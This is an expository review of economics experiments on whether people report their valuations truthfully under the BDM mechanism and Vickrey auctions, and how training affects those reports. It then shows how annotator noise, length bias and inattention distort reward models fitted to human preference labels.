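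A third experiment used two-way choices, which are closer to an annotator's task. Drichoutis and colleagues asked 610 people to choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of five pairs. People chose the safer lottery 41.5% of the time when the choices were hypothetical and 42.4% when one of them, selected at random, counted for real money. Paying for every choice did make people more cautious in some pairs. But these lotteries have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show which choices were closer to anyone's true preferences.

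An annotator who earns the same whichever response she marks is in much the same position as the hypothetical group. On this evidence, her fixed pay alone is a poor reason to expect her to be less accurate than someone with a few cents at stake.

### The pull of the price range

According to *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, economists once trusted the BDM mechanism so much that they often told participants it was in their interest to state their true price. Researchers later found that the range of possible prices still influenced sellers, and have since tried to find out why.

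Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2025), in *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan*, proposed that sellers were responding to risk. A seller who asks for the highest possible offer is almost certain to keep her card, which she can redeem for a known sum, while one who sets her price at zero always sells at whatever offer comes up. People who dislike uncertainty might therefore ask too much, especially when the range of offers is wide, because the researchers expected a high asking price to remove a lot of uncertainty in that case.

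This explanation is weak in theory because, under the BDM mechanism, an honest price leaves a seller at least as well off as any other price, whatever the offer. Even a very cautious seller therefore has no reason to misreport unless she dislikes variation in her earnings for its own sake. Even if she does, a moderately inflated price doesn't reduce that variation. If the card is worth $3 and offers go up to $12, she has to ask for more than about $10 before her earnings vary less than an honest seller's.

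Horlick and colleagues planned to recruit 300 people for a test in December 2025. Each person would price a $3 card three times, with offers up to $4, $6 and $12 in random order. They would then play a game that measures willingness to take risks. The game has 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb. A player decides how many boxes to collect and earns 10 cents for each, or nothing if the bomb is among them.

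Wider ranges led more people to ask too much, but Horlick and colleagues found no correlation between people's attitudes to risk and how far their prices moved.

The table compares average prices in this experiment and the earlier one by Drichoutis and colleagues with two simple predictions. One assumes that all sellers hold the first-price misconception, and the other assumes that they all pick a number at random from the range. The averages for the $1 card, and for the $3 card with offers up to $5, are calculated from Drichoutis and colleagues' regression estimates.

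| Experiment | Card's value | Highest offer | First-price misconception | Random answers | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $1 | $4 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.47 |
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $1 | $5 | $3.00 | $2.50 | $1.66 |
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $1 | $6 | $3.50 | $3.00 | $1.88 |
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $3 | $4 | $3.50 | $2.00 | $2.70 |
| Drichoutis and colleagues | $3 | $5 | $4.00 | $2.50 | $2.90 |
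| Drichoutis and colleagues | $3 | $6 | $4.50 | $3.00 | $3.16 |
| Horlick and colleagues | $3 | $4 | $3.50 | $2.00 | $2.68 |
| Horlick and colleagues | $3 | $6 | $4.50 | $3.00 | $3.41 |
| Horlick and colleagues | $3 | $12 | $7.50 | $6.00 | $5.45 |

Mixing only one of these types of seller with honest ones doesn't reproduce the whole pattern. The misconception can't produce an average below the card's value, and random answers can't lift the average for a $3 card above $3 when offers stop at $6. But if 9% of Drichoutis and colleagues' sellers held the misconception, a third answered at random and the rest were right on average, the predicted averages would be within three cents of all six observed ones.

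Matching Horlick and colleagues' averages requires larger shares, roughly 28% with the misconception and 46% answering at random. Even then, the predicted average for the $12 range is almost 20 cents too high. Averages also can't show whether a third of people answered at random, because they would be the same if everyone without the misconception moved partway from the true value towards the middle of the range. Since so few people named the exact value, a widespread shift towards the middle seems more plausible than some sellers answering honestly and the rest at random.

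Psychologists have found similar drifts in other numerical judgements. People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and their estimates move towards a number they have just seen (anchoring). *Loss Aversion, Expectations and Anchoring in the BDM Mechanism* (Vassilopoulos, Drichoutis and Nayga, 2018) tried to separate several such influences in a laboratory. The researchers varied the highest possible price, the largest possible loss, the distribution of prices and the way they asked for bids. Participants' bids responded to the highest possible price and to their expectations, but not to the largest possible loss.

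The first-price misconception can't easily explain why the highest price would affect buyers' bids. If prices are spread evenly from zero, a buyer with this misconception bids half her value, whatever the highest price is. Sellers with the misconception would raise their asking price by 50 cents for each dollar added to the highest price, so a range effect among sellers could come from either cause.

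A follow-up planned by Horlick and colleagues for February 2026 should help to separate these explanations. With offers up to $12, sellers with the misconception would ask $7.50, $9 and $10.50 for the $3, $6 and $9 cards. They would ask too much for the $9 card, whereas people pulled towards the middle would ask too little for it. The registry entry by Drichoutis, Horlick and Palma (2026), *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, dates from four days before the experiment was due to begin and gives no results.

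A drift towards the middle would also make the differences between reported values too small, as they were in Späth's experiment.

### Not knowing one's own value

The seller of a $2 card can read its value off the card, but someone bidding for a mug has to work out what it is worth to her, and may not bother. Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023), in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, argue that this could explain why people's bids change with the distribution of prices. On their account, the distribution doesn't change people's preferences, but it affects how much effort they put into working out what those preferences are.

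Suppose a mug is worth either $4 or $10 to a woman, with equal probability, and she would have to imagine using it every morning to find out which. If she doesn't, her best bid is the average, $7, which is $3 too high or $3 too low. By the formula for the expected loss, that error costs her an average of 37.5 cents when prices run up to $12 and 22.5 cents when they run up to $20. If avoiding the effort is worth 30 cents to her, she will find out the mug's value when the limit is $12 but not when it is $20. If every possible price were above $10, she would gain nothing by finding out.

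Like the consumers in Camara and colleagues' example, she would honestly bid the $7 she currently thinks the mug is worth, but her bid would not show how much she would value it on reflection.

Mamadehussene and Sguera support their theory with an experiment, but the theory can't explain the range effects in the table, because those sellers knew their cards' values. A broader version might, since working out the best price under an unfamiliar rule also takes effort, and a wide range makes that effort less worthwhile too. But people were no more careful when Drichoutis and colleagues paid them than when they didn't, which counts against the broader version.

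Far fewer of Rosato and Tymula's participants bid accurately for the travel mug than for the voucher, perhaps partly because they were unsure what the mug was worth to them. Someone that unsure could easily give one answer in the auction and another a few minutes later, even if she understood both tasks. The two measures differ too much for us to tell how much this uncertainty contributed.

People can even contradict themselves about which of two things they prefer. They may put a higher price on one gamble but choose the other when they see the two side by side. Lichtenstein and Slovic described this pattern, now called preference reversal, in 1971. Drichoutis and colleagues note that it persisted despite experimenters' best efforts to remove it, including Grether and Plott's in 1979.

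Some economists explain preference reversal by how people treat random payment rules rather than by a lack of settled preferences. Under either explanation, the prices a person gives can rank two options in the opposite order from her choices. Späth's evidence that prices preserve the order of two objects came from objects with fixed values, so it may not apply to things people have to evaluate for themselves.

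An annotator comparing two long answers is more like the woman with the mug than the seller of a $2 card. If the annotator earns the same for a quick guess as for a careful comparison, her label may be sincere but poorly informed, and explaining the rules more clearly would do little to improve it.

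## How training changes reported valuations

Training should help people who misunderstand a payment rule much more than people who don't know what a mug is worth to them. Experimenters have often combined worked examples, practice, feedback and advice in one session, so it's hard to tell which of them worked.

### A full course of training

Plott and Zeiler had no theory of where subjects' misconceptions come from, so in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005) they combined all the precautions that earlier experimenters had taken against them.

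They explained the BDM mechanism and told buyers that the best strategy was to offer the most they were willing to pay. To show why, they worked through one bid that was too low and one that was too high.

Participants also learned a method for finding their own value. A buyer should ask herself whether she would pay one cent, then two cents, and so on until she didn't care whether she ended up with the money or the item. In 14 practice rounds, participants sold and bought lotteries for real money while the experimenters corrected mistakes and answered questions in front of the group. Before the mug prices became binding, the experimenters asked participants to consider whether the price they had given was their true value and let them change it.

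Even the "untrained" participants in this debate had some preparation. Plott and Zeiler were responding to mug experiments that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990. Their instructions for repeating one of these experiments included a price list, two unpaid rounds with tokens of known value, and a statement that it was in participants' interest to report their true preferences. Kahneman and colleagues had given participants roughly this much help and still found that owners asked for more than buyers offered.

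### Does the gap disappear?

Economists call the difference between what sellers ask and what buyers offer the WTP–WTA gap. Kahneman and colleagues attributed it to loss aversion. They argued that an owner experiences giving up her mug as a loss, and that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Plott and Zeiler suspected instead that the gap arose because participants misunderstood the procedure.

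After the full course of training, buyers and sellers showed no significant gap in how they valued mugs. In the second experiment, 14 buyers offered $7.88 on average and 12 sellers asked for $5.71, with medians of $6.50 and $5.10. The difference was not statistically significant, and 26 people are too few to rule out a modest gap. Still, the buyers named higher prices on average, whereas loss aversion predicts that the sellers would.

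In that experiment, participants priced the mug before they played the paid lottery rounds, so paid practice wasn't needed for the result. The explanation, the examples, the advice or the invitation to reconsider could each have been enough, or something else about the session could have produced it.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) confirmed that the gap was absent for mugs under these procedures. But they found a persistent gap when people priced lotteries, and pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished lottery data also contained one. If the training had eliminated the gap for mugs by correcting misconceptions about the BDM mechanism, we would expect it to have done the same for lotteries.

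Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that the lotteries were the practice and that, because no training came before them, nobody should have expected the lottery answers to be free of mistakes. They accepted that their original abstract, which mentioned lotteries and mugs together before reporting no gap, should have described the lotteries as training tools.

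But the lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. The 26 people who priced a mug before any lottery round hadn't had paid practice either, and they showed no gap, so something about lotteries themselves must have mattered.

Plott and Zeiler argued that people misunderstood chance as well as the payment rule, and misunderstood them differently when buying than when selling. In Isoni and colleagues' experiment, 100 people each priced four of the larger lotteries as sellers and four as buyers. When selling, they asked for at least the largest prize 7.3% of the time and for no more than the smallest prize 1.8% of the time. When buying, they offered at least the largest prize 3.8% of the time and no more than the smallest 14% of the time. Plott and Zeiler's own data showed a similar asymmetry. They inferred that sellers tended to expect the large prize and buyers the small one. If so, buyers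 and sellers were pricing different things.

That reading is possible, but nobody asked participants what they expected, and the first-price misconception would produce much the same pattern. One lottery paid £3.50 or £1.50 with equal chances, so it was worth £2.50 on average. A buyer who valued it at £2.50 and believed she would pay her own bid would offer about £1.25 if prices started at zero. She would then count as someone who expected the small prize, even if she understood the odds. Plott and Zeiler call this part of their analysis tentative and allow that loss aversion might explain the lottery data.

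Some of the practice lotteries paid a fixed sum, such as 20 cents, with certainty, so they were effectively induced-value tests. In an average round, about 23% of Isoni and colleagues' participants misstated the value of a sure payment, compared with 3.4% of Plott and Zeiler's. Isoni and colleagues had used computerised instructions to avoid the personal corrections that Plott and Zeiler's participants received. The gap in error rates suggests that feedback from a person in the room reduces errors substantially. Such feedback may also make people seem to have learned more than they did, because an experimenter who corrects mistakes as they happen can end up supplying the answers.

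Isoni and colleagues' participants made far fewer irrational choices, only 3.6%, once the lotteries became uncertain. Plott and Zeiler thought this suspicious, but the drop is weaker evidence than it seems because the test was easier to pass with uncertain lotteries. A sure payment of 20 pence has only two acceptable prices on a five-pence scale, whereas any price between £1.50 and £3.50 was acceptable for a lottery that pays one of those sums.

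In their published reply, Plott and Zeiler (2011) maintained that all the mug data, including Isoni and colleagues', contradicted the endowment effect. Isoni and colleagues had proposed that the mug gap was instead missing because participants received cash for turning up, and people may spend money they have just been given more freely than their own. If so, buyers offered more because of the cash, not because they understood the rule. Plott and Zeiler objected that testing this would require running Kahneman and colleagues' original procedure with and without the payment, which Isoni and colleagues had not done.

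Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, then tried to replicate the mug result with extensive training and paid practice rounds, but sellers still asked for more than buyers offered. The gap remained even among people who had never chosen a dominated option in the lottery tasks, meaning one that another option would have beaten or equalled whatever happened. Experimenters in Taiwan, however, had reported that a similar programme of paid practice kept the gap small. Evidently, the training either doesn't work reliably or works only in combination with details that differ between laboratories.

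### A gap among people who understood

An experiment in Zurich in November 2014 tested understanding more strictly. The experimenters assigned 69 students to be buyers and 70 to be sellers, and first had them trade a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs. Each student chose whether to trade at each of 21 listed prices, from 0 to 20 francs. The screen showed what each choice would earn.

After choosing, the students had to work out their earnings at all 21 prices. Those who got everything right on the first attempt earned an extra 2 francs, and the rest had to correct their mistakes before they could continue. All the students then repeated the procedure with a box of chocolates. The experimenters did not tell them that it sold for 17 francs in shops.

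With the card, 98 of the 139 students (70.5%) switched at the right point, including 77% of the buyers and 64% of the sellers. The remaining errors had no clear direction. Eight buyers offered too little and eight too much. Nine sellers asked too little and 16 too much, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The chocolates still produced a large gap. The experimenters looked separately at 81 students who had switched at the right point for the card and calculated all their earnings for both the card and the chocolates correctly on the first attempt. Even these students asked for about 3 francs more as sellers than they offered as buyers.

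| Experiment | Good | Buyers' average | Sellers' average | Sellers minus buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plott and Zeiler, second experiment | Mug | $7.88 | $5.71 | −$2.17 |
| Zurich, all students | Card worth 8.50 francs | 8.43 francs | 9.01 francs | 0.58 francs |
| Zurich, all students | Chocolates | 4.78 francs | 8.62 francs | 3.84 francs |
| Zurich, the 81 who understood | Chocolates | 4.63 francs | 7.65 francs | 3.02 francs |
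| Zurich, the other 58 | Chocolates | 5.00 francs | 9.91 francs | 4.91 francs |

The gap was almost 2 francs larger among the other 58 students, mostly because sellers in that group asked for more, so misunderstanding may have widened it. The less accurate buyers offered slightly more than the accurate ones, but the first-price misconception would have led them to offer less.

The students who understood the payment rule also scored higher on reasoning tests, so they differed from the rest in more than their understanding of it. And someone who prices a card correctly may still misprice chocolates. Most of Rosato and Tymula's participants who bid honestly for a voucher did not bid honestly for a travel mug. The Zurich result makes it unlikely that confusion about the payment rule causes the whole gap, but it doesn't show that all 81 students reported what the chocolates were worth to them.

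### Why the gap doesn't show who misreports

Suppose that the average seller really values a good at vS and the average buyer at vB. Let eS and eB be the amounts by which the two groups overstate their values on average, with a negative number for an understatement. The gap between their reports is then

WTA − WTP = (vS − vB) + (eS − eB).

An experimenter who measures only the gap between buyers' and sellers' reported values can't tell how much each side contributed to it. The 3-franc gap in Zurich could mean that buyers understated their values by 3 francs, that sellers overstated theirs by 3 francs, or that each side was off by 1.5 francs. It could also mean that everyone reported honestly and that owning the chocolates made sellers value them more.

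Buyers and sellers can report the same average value for a mug even when their reports are inaccurate. If both groups overstate its value by $2, their averages agree. The same happens if the prices offered run up to $10 and everyone's answers shift towards $5, whatever they think of the mug. Training that brings the two averages together may therefore have corrected the errors or only made them equal.

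With an induced value, vS and vB are the same known number, so each group's error can be measured. On average, buyers of the Zurich card understated its value by 0.07 francs and sellers overstated it by 0.51 francs. The same errors with the chocolates would account for 0.58 francs of the 3.84-franc gap. This is only a rough estimate, because people may make larger errors with goods they have to value for themselves.

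The long dispute over mugs provides little evidence on whether untrained people under-report. Experiments that vary the training when the true value is known are more useful.

### Telling people that honesty pays

The simplest form of training is to tell bidders that they cannot gain by misreporting their valuations. Economists call an auction with this property strategy-proof. In *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof*, Masuda, Sakai and colleagues (2019) tested this training at Osaka University with a version of the Vickrey auction in which three people bid for two identical items.

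Each person submits one bid for a first item and another, no higher, for a second. The two highest of the six bids win. Someone who wins one item pays the highest losing bid made by a rival, and someone who wins both pays the sum of the two highest losing bids made by rivals. Suppose a woman bids 800 and 300 yen, one rival bids 600 and 400, and the other bids 500 and 200. She and the first rival win an item each, and she pays 500. As in the ordinary second-price auction, her own bids affect what she wins but not the prices she faces.

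Masuda and colleagues assigned participants values drawn at random from 0 to 1,000 yen. All participants heard the instructions and took a 17-question quiz on the rules, and most got full marks. The experimenter then gave one group of 63 a short written message and read it aloud: "You can maximize your earnings by bidding your values as they are". The message added that this was true whatever others bid. The experimenters asked this group to consider whether the advice was true, and left them free to ignore it. Another group of 48 received no advice. Both groups then played 25 paid rounds.

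| Bids | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 20.6% | 46.9% |
| Too high | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Too low | 16.1% | 7.8% |

Without advice, people over-reported about four times as often as they under-reported. The experimenters' advice more than doubled the share of truthful bids, cutting under-reporting by about half and over-reporting by over a quarter. Yet most bids remained untruthful, even though people had 25 rounds to try out the advice.

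Participants might have followed the advice out of obedience. To check, Masuda and colleagues gave the same advice to people in an auction where winners pay their own bids, which makes the advice wrong. It increased truthful bidding by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 26 in the Vickrey auction, and roughly nine in ten bids were below the bidder's true value with or without it.

This is good evidence that people don't follow such advice blindly, but weaker evidence that they understood why it was right. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, almost anyone can see that bidding their full value leaves no profit, and so reject the advice. In the Vickrey auction, someone who can't tell whether the advice is right may trust the experimenter. But Masuda and colleagues found that the advice had more effect on people who understood the rules well, which suggests that at least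 some of them checked it.

Masuda and colleagues cite an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov (2018) on matching procedures, which assign people to places according to the preferences they report. Participants told the truth more often when the experimenters said that doing so was in their interest, but less often when given a detailed explanation of how the procedure worked. People may find it easier to accept a correct conclusion than to derive it from complicated rules.

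### Letting people work it out

Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, looked for a way to teach people that bidding honestly is in their interest without telling them so. They ran the same kind of two-item auction with 184 Osaka students, who all first took a quiz on the rules and averaged more than nine out of ten.

They then took one of two versions of another ten-question quiz. In one, students played a bidder who valued the first item at 700 yen and the second at 400. They had six pairs of bids to choose from, one of which matched these values. By working through the questions, they could discover that no other pair did better. In the other version, students calculated earnings but got no such hints. Both versions paid 100 yen for each correct answer, so the groups had similar amounts of practice and money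 before the auction.

Students who took the quiz with hints bid truthfully more often. Those who scored higher on the quiz were also more likely to bid truthfully, although a talent for puzzles could help with both tasks. Since almost everyone already knew the rules, Serizawa and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to truthful bidding was failing to see that it was the best strategy under those rules.

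This distinction helps explain why Rosato and Tymula found no clear link between people's scores on comprehension questions and the accuracy of their bids. A person can correctly calculate what a bid of 600 would earn without ever comparing it with a bid of 700. If a quiz tests only the calculation, she will pass and be counted as trained.

Serizawa and colleagues also tested whether people misreport because of how they feel about their rivals. For example, a bidder may raise her bid out of spite to make someone else pay more. The experimenters had half of the students bid against computers and told them that the computers' bids were random. Many of these students still bid untruthfully, and the hints helped against both human and computer rivals. Replacing human rivals with computers had a less robust effect than the hints did.

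Despite the misreporting, the auctions in every group were about 98% efficient, meaning that the items went to bidders who valued them nearly as highly as possible. As with Späth's sellers, the reports were better at ranking values than at measuring them. But people could misrank many close pairs without lowering efficiency much, because giving an item to someone who values it at 790 yen instead of someone who values it at 800 barely reduces the total value.

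### Practice, feedback and confidence

Cason and Plott's sellers did better with a second card, so some people learn from a single round. In *The Role of Confidence in Truthful Revelation of Private Values*, Parkhurst and Nowell (2014) gave people eight rounds to learn. They recruited 53 students in Utah to buy or sell a coffee mug under the BDM mechanism. Each student received a new resale value between $2 and $18 in every round, so how much they liked the mug itself didn't matter.

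The students heard an explanation of the rule and took a quiz, which the experimenters went over with them. After each round, the students calculated their gains or losses, and someone checked the sums. Across the eight rounds, buyers reported truthfully about 75% of the time and sellers about 68%. Both shares were far higher than in Cason and Plott's experiment, but all the students received the same preparation, so it's impossible to tell which part of it increased truthful reporting.

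Halfway through their experiment, after four rounds, Parkhurst and Nowell handed out a strategy sheet that showed how prices above and below the resale value affected profits. Filling it in was voluntary, and nobody reviewed the answers. The sheet had no statistically significant effect on truthful reporting. In Osaka, by contrast, students earned money for each correct answer to a similar exercise and then went through the solutions. An optional exercise without feedback is probably less effective than one with payment and feedback, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

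The study mainly tested whether confidence could identify the students who understood. Before bidding, students rated their comfort as a buyer or seller from 1 to 10. Parkhurst and Nowell estimated that a buyer with a $10 mug would bid about $8.66 if she rated her comfort at 5, and about $9.29 if she rated it at 8. Sellers with the same mug would ask for $10.14 and $10.23 at those ratings. The gap narrowed as confidence rose, mainly because confident buyers under-reported less. Part of the remaining gap may come from the 25-cent steps between prices, since an honest buyer gains nothing by agreeing to pay exactly what the mug is worth.

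Changes in confidence during the session look even more informative. Sellers who were less comfortable at the end than at the start reported truthfully in only 13% of rounds, compared with 78% for the others. For buyers, the figures were 33% and 80%. But only four sellers and three buyers became less comfortable, and some of them may have lost confidence because they had just lost money. The experimenters also didn't tell students which end of the scale meant the greatest comfort. A drop in confidence may be a useful warning sign, but these results don't show that making people more confident would make them more accurate.

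### Asking about one price at a time

A price list removes some of the reasoning that BDM normally requires. When a buyer names a single figure, she has to understand that it won't determine what she pays. On a list, each line states the price, and she only has to decide whether she would rather have the good or the money. Because she doesn't name a bid, she can't mistake it for the price she will pay, as people with the first-price misconception do.

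People seem to find it easier to answer yes or no to a list of prices than to state a maximum price. In *Quick and easy?* (Asioli, Mignani and Alfnes, 2021), 165 people in Norway tasted and valued five snack bars. Of these, 81 stated a maximum price and 84 answered yes or no to nine prices. On a seven-point scale, the list scored 5.95 for ease of understanding and the single price scored 5.59. The gap was larger for ease of deciding on an answer, at 4.93 against 4.22. People took about 16 seconds per bar with the list and 12 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

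The valuations did not differ significantly between the two methods. People who used the list offered more in nine out of ten comparisons, averaging about 9.8 kroner overall, compared with 8.8 for those who named a figure. If that difference is real, naming a figure may have led people to under-report. The list may equally have raised their offers, because its prices ran from 6 to 30 kroner and most of the bars were worth less to people than the midpoint of 18. Asioli and colleagues also ran the two methods on different days. Since nobody knows what the bars were really worth to the tasters, the experiment shows that people prefer the list but not that they answer it more honestly.

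Asioli and colleagues also found that two-thirds of the single-figure bids ended in 0 or 5. Many people apparently think in coarse steps even when they can name any amount, so a list may lose less detail than expected.

The Zurich card is a better test of accuracy because its value was known. There, 70.5% of students answered correctly, compared with 16.7% of Cason and Plott's sellers. The wider steps on the Zurich list explain little of this difference. When the Zurich experimenters applied a 50-cent margin to Cason and Plott's data, the share rose only to about 23%. But the Zurich students also received longer instructions, saw the result of each choice on the screen and had to calculate their earnings before confirming their answers. The Ugandan experiment, which changed fewer other things, provided only weak evidence that lists work better. The format may help, but most of the improvement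 in Zurich could have come from the other help students received.

### Better reports or different preferences

Training might change what people want, or what they think the experimenter wants to hear, as well as how accurately they report. Parkhurst and Nowell trace this objection to Sugden, who argued in 2009 that training procedures can influence people's preferences. The objection is especially strong for a method like Plott and Zeiler's. Telling buyers to start at one cent and work up, and sellers to start high and work down, could push the two groups towards each other. Asking them to reconsider could then push them closer still.

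A later mug experiment tested that last request separately. The 26 buyers and 27 sellers received advice, numerical examples and practice similar to Plott and Zeiler's. At first, buyers offered $2.59 on average and sellers asked for $4.87. The experimenters then asked everyone to consider whether their price was their actual value and to submit a price again. Buyers then offered $3.12 on average and sellers asked for $4.22, which cut the gap from $2.28 to $1.10.

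Almost half of the participants changed their price, and 22 of those 25 moved it in the direction that would narrow the gap. The remaining gap was, narrowly, no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The other parts of the procedure had left a large gap, and a single question had halved it. An experimenter who looked only at the final prices could have wrongly concluded that training had removed the gap.

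The people who revised their prices may have realised that they had been bargaining, or they may have taken the question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The mug's value to them was unknown, so their final prices could have been closer to that value or further from it than their first ones.

Repeated practice raises a similar problem. People who see a market price in one round tend to move their valuations towards it in the next, even when the price contains no useful information. Economists call this shaping. If buyers start low and sellers start high, both may drift towards the prices they have seen, and the gap between them will shrink even if they haven't learned to report their valuations more honestly.

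Much of this objection does not apply to induced values. An instruction can change how much someone likes a mug, but it can't change the amount a card can be redeemed for. If a card is redeemable for $2 and training moves reports closer to $2, the reports have become more accurate. Parkhurst and Nowell also checked for shaping and found no link between students' bids and the price drawn in the previous round.

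The Osaka advice is also reassuring because it reduced both overbidding and underbidding. If it had simply encouraged higher bids or more caution, one of these errors would have become more common. A general shift in how generous or competitive people felt can't easily explain why both fell.

A person can nevertheless pass an induced-value test by learning to write down the number on the card, which won't help her price something without a number on it. This may partly explain why the Zurich students were accurate about the card but still disagreed by 3 francs about the chocolates. Another possible explanation is that the chocolates really were worth more to the students who owned them. In that case, further training to close the gap would have made their reports less honest.

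## How misreported comparisons change a reward model

An annotator who undervalues both responses by the same factor still picks the better one, as with the blue and white mugs. But annotators can make a preference look weaker than it is by choosing less reliably than their preferences warrant, because developers estimate how much better response A is than response B from how often annotators choose A. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the arithmetic for one kind of noise. Doubling that noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so annotators who would have labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time.

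The labels alone can't show whether annotators care little about a difference or care a lot but choose erratically, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged (*The Missing Coefficients*, 2026).

Random mistakes in the comparisons mostly shrink the gaps between the scores a reward model gives responses, but a bias that annotators share can reverse which response scores higher.

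### Random mistakes

Suppose A's true reward is 2 higher than B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose A 88% of the time. If they also click the wrong button for one label in five, A's share falls to 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 73%. A reward model fitted to these labels still ranks A first, but by a gap of about 1, half the true gap.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly different annotator, who judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The result is the same if she flips a coin for 40% of pairs, because half of those labels match the ones she would have given anyway.

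The table shows what happens to gaps of other sizes when one label in five is wrong.

| True gap | Share choosing A, no mistakes | Share choosing A, with mistakes | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

However much better A is, B still gets at least 20% of the labels, so the fitted reward gap can't exceed 1.39. Misclicks therefore shrink strong preferences the most, and the reward model will fit nearly the same gap whether an annotator finds A far better than B or only moderately better.

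This uneven shrinking can reverse the ranking of two responses that annotators never compare directly. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If one label in five is wrong, the fitted gap between A and D is 1.36, and the other two gaps are 0.99 each. The reward model therefore places B 1.97 above D, which ranks it above A. Comparing A with B as often as the other pairs would restore the correct order.

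Smaller gaps also take more labels to detect. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed to establish which of two responses is better. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples this bound.

Experiments with artificial noise broadly fit these predictions. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data with different shares of random labels and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% when half were random and 53.2% when all were. In a simple simulated world, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* worked as well as before when the noise rose by a tenth, but worse when it doubled.

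*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a predicted scaling trend persisted even though 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from those a noiseless judge would have given. The fit was slightly looser, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, because the labels came from the Bradley–Terry model and so had exactly the randomness it assumes. It also shows that a third of labels can favour the worse response without any misclicks, so a high estimated noise rate in real data need not mean that annotators misclicked. For example, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, a common set of human preference labels.

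*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's labels contradicted the known reward 60% of the time in one robot-hand dataset and 55% of the time in another. Labels chosen at random would contradict it about 50% of the time. Unless the excess arose by chance, people must have leaned towards something the reward did not measure.

### A pull towards the longer answer

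Length is a likely source of such a bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful as a common error in preference data.

Suppose A is better than B by 1, but B's greater length adds 1.5 in its favour. Annotators then choose as if B were better by 0.5, so A wins 38% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model learns the wrong order. More labels from the same annotators would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct it.

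Xing's model combines this kind of pull with inattention. The chance that an annotator chooses A is a logistic function of

η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better she would find A after careful thought, β is how much attention she pays, and η is the pull of things like length, format or the order of the responses. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, inattention only rescales the rewards. If each response has its own fixed bonus for length, the Bradley–Terry model can still fit the labels perfectly, so a developer who checks the fit will see nothing wrong.

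Inattention matters more when annotators are also biased, because it shrinks the effect of the quality difference (βΔ) but not the bias (η). Suppose A is better by 1 and B's length adds 0.8 in its favor. An attentive annotator (β = 1) chooses A 55% of the time. If her attention falls by half, A's advantage counts for only 0.5 and she chooses A 43% of the time. Neither the bias nor the inattention alone would have reversed the order. An annotator who skims in effect under-reports the difference in quality while giving length its full weight.

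Xing looks for such a pull in an older experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with about as large an increase in the odds of choosing it as one full step in accuracy. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so the data don't show that looking caused the choice.

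Some users want detail, and an annotator who shares their taste reports her preference truthfully when she picks the longer answer. The 1.5 in the example counts as misreporting only if she would reject the longer answer on reflection, or if her instructions told her to ignore length.

### When some annotators are less careful than others

Now suppose that half of the annotators prefer A by 1 and the other half prefer B by 1. If both groups are equally careful, each response wins half the time and the reward model scores them equally. But if the group that prefers B gets one label in five wrong, its members choose A 36% of the time instead of 27%, while the other group still chooses A 73% of the time. Across both groups, A wins about 55% of the time, so the reward model scores A about 0.2 higher than B.

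With these numbers, A stays ahead until the less careful group, which prefers B, makes up more than 62% of annotators. The group that makes more mistakes has less influence over the chatbot, even though neither group misstated its preference on purpose.

*CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few clean labels to correct for noise that varies from one comparison to the next. In one of its examples, annotators value emotional validation and so choose a response that ranks lower under the "true" preference. That looks more like a different preference than noise. In the two-group example, a developer who took the clean labels from only one group would settle the disagreement in that group's favour.

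Annotators can also be more careful on some pairs than on others. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, but A's advantage over B or C is hard to see. Annotators might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%.

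No set of scores can reproduce those three percentages exactly. Xing looked for the same kind of inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 chatbots, excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. About 4.2% of the variation could not be reproduced by any set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling different users and prompts, so it is only weak evidence that attention varied.

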